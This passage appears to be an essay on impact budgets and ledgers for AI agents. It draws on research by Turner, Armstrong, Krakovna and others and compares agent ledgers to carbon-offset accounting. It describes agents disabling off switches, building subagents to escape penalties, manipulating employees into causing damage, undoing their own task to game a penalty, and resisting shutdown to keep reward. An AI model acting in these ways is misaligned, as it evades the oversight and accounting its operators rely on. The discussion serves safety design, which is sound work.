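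Turner compared the two penalties in a gridworld where an agent could disable its own off switch. With an earlier version based on other goals, the agent disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less. With the new penalty, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less, which gave the designer more room for error.

Armstrong answered that the new formula still compares each action with doing nothing. Once a subagent exists, the original agent can do nothing and incur no further penalty. He also argued that the agent might be able to build the subagent without raising P at any step, by making each step leave it no better off than a pause would. Turner broadly agreed that an agent could undermine the measure by restricting its own future actions, and left open whether any design would remove the incentive. He expected a solution because earlier objections had turned out to be fixable. This objection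 had survived all his other changes, but he considered that only weak evidence that it was harder to fix.

The revised penalty closes the original gap, in which an agent grows more capable without affecting the abilities on a list. The remaining problem affects any penalty that applies only while one particular agent is acting. A company can avoid it by charging its budget for changes in the world, such as wrong merges and leaked addresses, and charging them to the principal, so that they count even when the original agent is idle. Turner was attracted to measuring abilities because the designer needn't list every kind of harm in advance, and this approach gives up that advantage. It also works only for effects that the ledger can trace to the principal, which is harder when other people are involved.

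### Charging an agent for other people's effects

If the ledger charges the merging subagent for every error in the customer database, whoever makes it, the subagent can save hours by stopping employees from editing records, for example by locking the files while it works. Charging it only for its own errors would instead let it save hours by getting an employee to do the risky merges.

Turner described this dilemma in 2018 and tried to solve it with a more careful comparison. At every step, the agent predicts what would happen if it stopped now and what would happen if it took one more action and then stopped. In both predictions, other people are free to react. The agent is responsible for any effect that appears only in the second prediction and then happens. This removes the agent's reason to restrain people, because their own choices don't count against it. But an agent could still threaten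 or manipulate someone into causing the damage. Turner doubted that any formula could distinguish coercion from ordinary influence without a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

He later argued that measuring abilities instead of effects avoids the dilemma. A commenter on Armstrong's post disagreed, saying that the penalty has a gap because it treats people and subagents alike. The commenter compared the problem to a couple whose son breaks a vase, where responsibility depends on the child's age, among other things. Turner replied that responsibility was a red herring in measuring impact. That may be true of a measure that only has to keep one agent from becoming too powerful, but the company has to deduct the hours from one of several accounts in its ledger, so it can't avoid deciding who is responsible.

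Turner also suspected that a solution might resemble the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Each participant's share is the average amount they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. Suppose an agent proposes a bad merge and an employee approves it, causing 10 hours of repairs that neither could have caused alone. Whoever joins second adds all 10 hours, and each is second in one of the two possible orders, so each is responsible for 5 hours.

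This is a fair way to share blame, but it can leave some damage out of the budget. If the ledger covers agents but not employees, it will record only 5 of the 10 hours. Charging the full 10 to everyone whose involvement was necessary would instead count the same damage twice in the total.

### Charging whoever asked for the work

Governments face a similar choice in counting emissions. Producer-based accounting, the basis of most national targets, assigns emissions to the country where they occur, while consumer-based accounting assigns them to the country that uses the resulting product.

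Suppose a country makes and uses 100 tonnes of steel a year, and making each tonne emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Half of the production then moves abroad, to a plant that emits 2.5 tonnes per tonne of steel. Under producer-based accounting, the country's emissions fall from 200 tonnes to 100. Under consumer-based accounting, they rise to 225 tonnes, the true total, so only this method shows that the move increased emissions. The leakage rate is 125/100, or 125%.

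The two methods also give countries different incentives. Perino and colleagues show that when one country in a trading system makes its production more expensive, emissions leak to its neighbours. When it instead reduces demand, for example by taxing the carbon in what people consume, the leakage is negative, because people buy less from polluting plants abroad as well as at home. Neither method prevents leakage through cheaper fuel.

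Consumer-based accounting needs far more data, since it requires tracing emissions through foreign supply chains. It also holds buyers responsible for factories they don't run. The EU's border charge is a compromise, because European producers pay for their emissions wherever they sell their goods, and importers pay for emissions abroad.

For agents, the producer is whoever makes the change and the consumer is the principal that wanted the work done.

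| Who makes the wrong merges | Producer-based charge goes to | Consumer-based charge goes to |
|---|---|---|
| The company's subagent, on the company's records | The company | The company |
| An outside service, on the company's records | The service | The company |
| The company's subagent, on work for another firm | The company | The other firm |

The consumer-based charge is the better basis for the company's cap, because the company can't reduce it by sending the same work elsewhere. The producer-based record is still useful for finding which agent or service needs fixing. The company shouldn't add the two together, because a mistake by an outside service that appears in both would count twice.

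The ledger could apply the charge when work leaves the company, much as the EU does at its border. Suppose the merging subagent is about to send 200 doubtful pairs to the data-cleaning service. The subagent would get about 10% of them wrong itself, and each wrong merge takes half an hour to repair, so the ledger reserves 10 hours before the pairs are sent. If the service can prove that it gets only 4% wrong, the ledger reserves 4 hours instead. If the service repairs its own mistakes, the company can deduct that work too, just as importers deduct carbon prices already paid abroad. The subagent then has a reason to choose a careful service over one that keeps no records. A small service that does good work but can't afford an audit will lose business, which is a milder version of the problem developing countries object to in the EU's charge.

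Requests to employees should be charged more lightly, because the company wants agents to ask for help with difficult cases. If employees get 3% of the doubtful pairs wrong, the charge for passing 200 pairs to them should be 3 hours. Asking then uses less of the subagent's budget than guessing, but the expected damage still appears in the ledger. The time employees spend deciding should be recorded in a separate account.

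An agent can still influence someone without making a request. For example, the merging subagent might write a misleading summary that leads an employee to combine two customers' records. The ledger has no request to charge for, and automatically charging for everything employees do after reading an agent's messages would again give the agent an incentive to restrain them. Somebody independent of the project, such as the manager of the repair staff, should therefore be able to read the messages that led to a serious mistake and add the charge afterwards.

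## Credit for undoing or compensating an effect

Suppose the merging subagent wrongly combines 40 pairs of records and deletes the originals, and the ledger charges 20 hours. The next day the subagent finds the originals in an old backup and splits the pairs again. Keeping the full charge would overstate the damage, and the subagent would gain nothing from having looked for the backup. But if the ledger returns the hours, other agents can use them to cover new damage, so a refund for a repair that didn't work lets the real damage exceed the cap.

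Agents could also claim credit for preventing harm they didn't cause, for example by correcting an employee's faulty spreadsheet before it leads to errors in a month of invoices. Or they could claim credit for an unrelated benefit. After wasting 5 hours of staff time with a dead link, the emailing subagent might tidy the company's phone list and ask for the 5 hours to be restored to its budget. All these credits are called offsets.

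### The vase on the conveyor belt

Some impact measures accidentally reward an agent for undoing an effect. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a vase towards the belt's end, where the vase will fall off and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt.

The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the run. If the penalty is 1 point per step of deviation and a run lasts 20 steps, an agent that earns 50 points for saving the vase and then does nothing ends with about 31. An agent that puts the vase back on the belt after collecting the points keeps most of the 50. Agents trained with several versions of the penalty learned to put the vase back, which scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. In the records job, the same incentive would lead the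 copying subagent to copy the records, collect its reward and delete the copies.

The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, and every version of the penalty that used it passed the test. But this baseline can also remove the agent's reason to clean up. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent gets the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it then closes it. After that, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty.

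One recommendation is to return to the inaction baseline and reward the agent for as long as its task stays done, for example at every step when the vase is off the belt. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects. Many tasks are never clearly complete. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved.

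Both groups agree that an agent should undo effects that were only a means to its task, such as opening the door to get to the shop, but not effects that were the point of the task, such as saving the vase from the belt. A ledger can use this distinction more easily than a formula can, because someone has already decided which effects to charge for. The company asked for the copied records, so the ledger doesn't charge for them and there is nothing to refund. It does charge for a temporary file of customer data that the subagent left on a shared disk, so deleting that file could earn a refund.

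Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that undoing something soon afterwards is often what people want, but reversing an old change can do serious harm if others have made decisions based on it. For example, if customers have spent three weeks editing a merged record, splitting it is a new action that counts separately against the impact budget.

### Why Turner's budget gives no refunds

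Turner penalized each action separately, which rules out what he called ex post offsetting, such as smashing the rescued vase to bring the total down. Separate penalties also let the agent judge a plan the same way halfway through as at the start, as he also wanted.

An agent can still use ex ante offsetting, which means setting something in motion early that will shrink a later penalty. For example, before a risky merge, the subagent might set up an automatic reply that keeps complaints from reaching staff. To prevent this, Turner proposed a prohibitive penalty on any action that doesn't make the agent's own goal easier to achieve than doing nothing would. He thought this might be too strict but preferred that to being too lax. It does look too strict for the records job, because it would penalize making a backup before a merge, which doesn't help finish the merge. It would also penalize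 closing the door on the way to the shop, which doesn't help the agent get there.

Turner needed such a strict rule because his agent calculates its own impact. If someone else checks the repair, the company can give the agent credit for it. But the checker has to be competent, and carbon markets show that such checks can fail badly.

### Credits for cuts that would have happened anyway

The developer of a carbon project might protect a forest or hand out efficient stoves. The developer estimates what emissions would have been without the project and receives one credit for each tonne saved. A company can buy a credit to make up for a tonne of its own emissions. This works only if the saving would not have happened anyway, it lasts, and only one party counts it.

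Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, examined the first test, along with whether developers had exaggerated the size of the savings. They combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, accepting only experiments and comparisons with a credible control. For each project they calculated

real share = additionality × tonnes saved / credits issued.

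Additionality runs from 0, if the project would have gone ahead without the credits, to 1, if it depended on them.

| Project type | Real share of credits | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | none detected | Plants with credits were no less profitable than plants without them |
| Forest management in the US | none detected | Owners enrolled forests that they were already logging lightly |
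| Cookstoves | 11% | Developers overestimated how much fuel the stoves saved |
| Destroying SF₆, an industrial gas | 16% | Factories made extra gas to destroy |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% | Developers predicted too much deforestation |
| Destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant | 68% | Factories made extra gas, but less of it |

Of the 972 million credits covered, about 812 million probably didn't represent real savings. The studies covered only a fifth of all credits issued. Counting "none detected" as zero may slightly understate the real share, but Probst and colleagues also left out several problems that would lower it.

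In a randomised trial with 187 households in India, families with a new cookstove burned about as much wood as families without one, partly because 40% of them kept using the old stove too. A developer who counted only the stoves handed out would have missed this.

The waste gas projects show most clearly how refunds can encourage damage. Hardly anyone would destroy these gases without being paid or forced to, so the credits easily pass the additionality test. But the credits were worth so much that factories had a reason to produce more waste gas. At two Russian projects, SF₆ waste rose suddenly once the owners could earn credits for destroying it, and reached up to 85 times the standard estimate. An agent would have the same incentive if repairing damage restored more of its budget than causing the damage used up.

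### The dispute over forest projects

REDD+ projects sell credits for preventing deforestation. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023) compared each project with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unprotected areas with a similar history of deforestation. According to Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts study finds* (2023), about 94% of the credits didn't represent real cuts in carbon emissions. Verra, the largest certifier, called the method flawed but was already revising its own standards.

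Defenders replied in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023). They argue that correcting two calculation errors alone would raise the share of real credits by 62%, presumably from about 6% to 10%. They also say the study may have missed 90% or more of the deforestation that projects prevented, in which case most of the credits could be real. Finally, they object that the study gave no margin of error for the credits and generalized from 24 projects that weren't a random sample of the 103 registered with Verra.

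Later work supports the defenders' view that the projects reduced deforestation, but not their defence of the credits. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects, which made up 45% of those producing credits by 2020. Deforestation was lower than in the comparison areas at 36 of the 44, but the difference was statistically significant at only 12. A typical project had prevented about a quarter of the deforestation it claimed. Together, the projects had claimed 10.7 times too much (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5), although three had prevented more than they claimed.

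Swinfield and colleagues also tested the industry's objection that global satellite maps miss deforestation that the projects' own maps detect. Inside the project areas, the global map showed more deforestation, with a median of 0.26% of the forest lost each year, compared with 0.17% on the projects' maps. They attribute the overclaiming to developers' forecasts and the choice of comparison areas. One project in Peru took an average of 25.5 hours to reach, while its comparison area was easier for loggers and farmers to reach, at 13.8 hours.

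An agent claiming credit for prevention would have the same freedom to choose its comparison. The merging subagent could say that a careless agent would have made 120 wrong merges, and claim credit for 80 because it made only 40. Swinfield and colleagues conclude that certifiers should calculate credits afterwards, from what happened in comparable places, and leave the assessment to people with no stake in the result.

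The projects still appear to have done some good. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, reports that REDD+ projects cut deforestation by 47% relative to comparison areas, although the absolute reductions were small. Tang and colleagues also found partial gains in 2025, according to iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre. Julia Jones, one of Swinfield's coauthors, says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection tropical forests despite being oversold tenfold* that "bad credits" do not necessarily mean "bad projects". A company could likewise praise an agent for useful work without letting it do more damage in return.

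### Credits that burn, and credits that count twice

A forest can burn down after it has earned credits. Forest projects therefore put some of their credits into a shared reserve called a buffer pool, and the programme cancels credits from the pool when trees are lost. California's pool is supposed to guarantee the stored carbon for 100 years, but a 2022 analysis by Grayson Badgley and colleagues found that wildfires had used up nearly a fifth of it in less than a decade. That was at least 95% of the part meant to cover a century of fires. The analysis also found that a single tree disease, sudden oak death, could use up everything set aside for diseases and insects. New projects add credits to the pool, but they also add forests that can burn.

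The problem extends beyond California. Probst and colleagues cite a recalculation that found 57 forest projects registered with Verra had received, on average, 26.5% more credits than sensible risk management would allow.

Pools work best when losses are independent. Suppose agents restore 20 damaged databases, each restoration has a 5% chance of failing later, and the company withholds a tenth of every refund. If the failures are independent and the refunds are equal, the reserve covers every failure about 92% of the time. But if all 20 restorations used the same faulty script, they could all fail, and the reserve would cover only two. The company would be safer withholding each refund until someone has checked that repair.

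Double counting can happen without anyone lying. An efficient stove saves firewood, so more trees stay standing, and a nearby forest project may claim credit for the same trees. According to Probst and colleagues, more than half of cookstove projects are in areas that also have projects to prevent deforestation. In the records job, the copying subagent might restore a deleted file that the merging subagent needs to split its records, and both might claim credit for the recovery.

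### What the EU proposed in July 2026

The European Commission proposed using two kinds of credit from outside the emissions trading system. One kind is for emission cuts abroad, which the EU could buy from 2036. The European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System and market stability reserve* (2026), a summary of the proposal, puts the number at 260 million credits. Emissions within the EU could then fall by 85% by 2040 instead of 90%, so companies in the trading system could emit more. If these credits were no better than the ones Probst and colleagues examined, only about 42 million would represent real cuts. The Commission says it wants high-integrity credits, so the past average may be too pessimistic, but the number of real cuts would still depend heavily on how well the credits are checked.

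The other kind is for removing carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently. The Commission would fund these removals by selling the 250 million extra allowances mentioned earlier, one for each tonne removed. Only certified removals inside the EU would qualify, the storage sites would have to follow the trading system's monitoring rules, and someone would be liable if the gas escaped.

This is closer to a sound refund, because inspectors can measure stored gas more directly than deforestation that never happened. One weakness is that the EU may have to issue some of the allowances before the carbon is in the ground.

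### Refunds and restored files in software

In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described how to split a long job into steps and pair each step with a compensating transaction, an action that reverses its effect. If a travel program books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The result may still differ from the starting state, because the airline may keep a fee and someone else may have missed the last hotel room while it was booked.

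Some repairs leave good evidence and others leave almost none.

| Effect | Attempted repair | What someone can check | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken payment | Refund | The bank's record of the returned money | Fees and delay |
| Deleted file | Copy from a backup | Whether the copy matches the last recorded version | Work lost while the file was missing |
| Wrong merge | Splitting the records | Both records against the originals | Letters already sent to the wrong person |
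| Dead link in an email | Second email | Whether the new link works | Time customers wasted on the first one |
| Address sent to a stranger | Request to delete it | Very little | The stranger may have read or copied it |

An email can't be undone once someone has read it. A mail system can delete an unopened message from an inbox, but it may have no record of whether the recipient saw a preview or forwarded a copy. The company could instead hold every outgoing email for ten minutes. If the subagent cancels a message during that time, the server's log shows that it never left, and the ledger can safely return the whole charge. For the same reason, engineers put steps they can't reverse at the end of a job, so the emailing subagent should write to customers only after staff have checked the merges.

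Additionality, meaning whether the agent itself caused the improvement, matters less when an agent undoes its own damage than when it claims to have prevented someone else's. To refund an earlier charge, the company only has to find out how much loss remains, regardless of who repaired the rest. PocketOS got its database back because Railway had offsite backups, and the agent deserved no credit for that. But if a ledger had charged the agent for a permanent loss of the data, the entry should still have been corrected.

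### A rule for granting refunds

The ledger can calculate a refund as

refund = original charge − verified remaining loss, or zero if the remaining loss is larger.

The remaining loss can't be negative, so the refund can't exceed the original charge. If the remaining loss turns out to exceed the charge, the ledger should deduct the difference.

The charge for the 40 wrong merges was 20 hours. After the subagent splits the records, an employee spends 2 hours checking all 80 customers and finds that eight records from the backup are out of date. Correcting them takes another 2 hours. The remaining loss is the 4 hours spent checking and correcting, so the ledger returns 16 hours.

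The upper limit on credit matters most when an agent recovers something worth more than its charge. In Mohammadi's simulation, a $50,000 purchase had a charge of $26,000. If an agent returned the goods for a full refund and the ledger credited all $50,000, the agent would gain $24,000 of budget. Ten such returns would add $240,000 to a budget of $250,000. The Russian factories earned credits in a similar way, by making gas in order to destroy it. The limit caps the credit at $26,000, so the agent recovers its charge but gains no extra budget.

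The budget units should stay blocked until someone other than the agent that did the damage or the repair verifies the recovery. A timeout doesn't prove recovery, as the example of three payments made with permission for two showed. Each refund should name the charge it reverses, so that two agents can't claim the same recovery. If a repair later fails, the ledger should restore the charge. A refund that arrives after the budget period ends should expire, like any other unused units.

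Preventing harm that the agent didn't cause should earn no units. If agents regularly catch employees' mistakes, staff will have more time for repairs, and the company can raise the cap at its next review, based on timesheets. That way nobody has to guess what would have happened in each case. Tidying the phone list should earn nothing either, since it doesn't give back the 5 hours that staff spent answering customers.

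Compensating the person who was harmed moves the loss to whoever pays. If an agent's mistake costs a customer €30 in bank fees and the company reimburses the customer, the company has lost the €30 instead. The ledger should therefore move the charge to the company's money account rather than cancel it.

Even if the company verifies refunds, it should keep a separate total of charges before refunds. An agent that causes and repairs 15 hours of damage every day may use little of its budget, but the damage will remain if the backup it relies on is ever missing.
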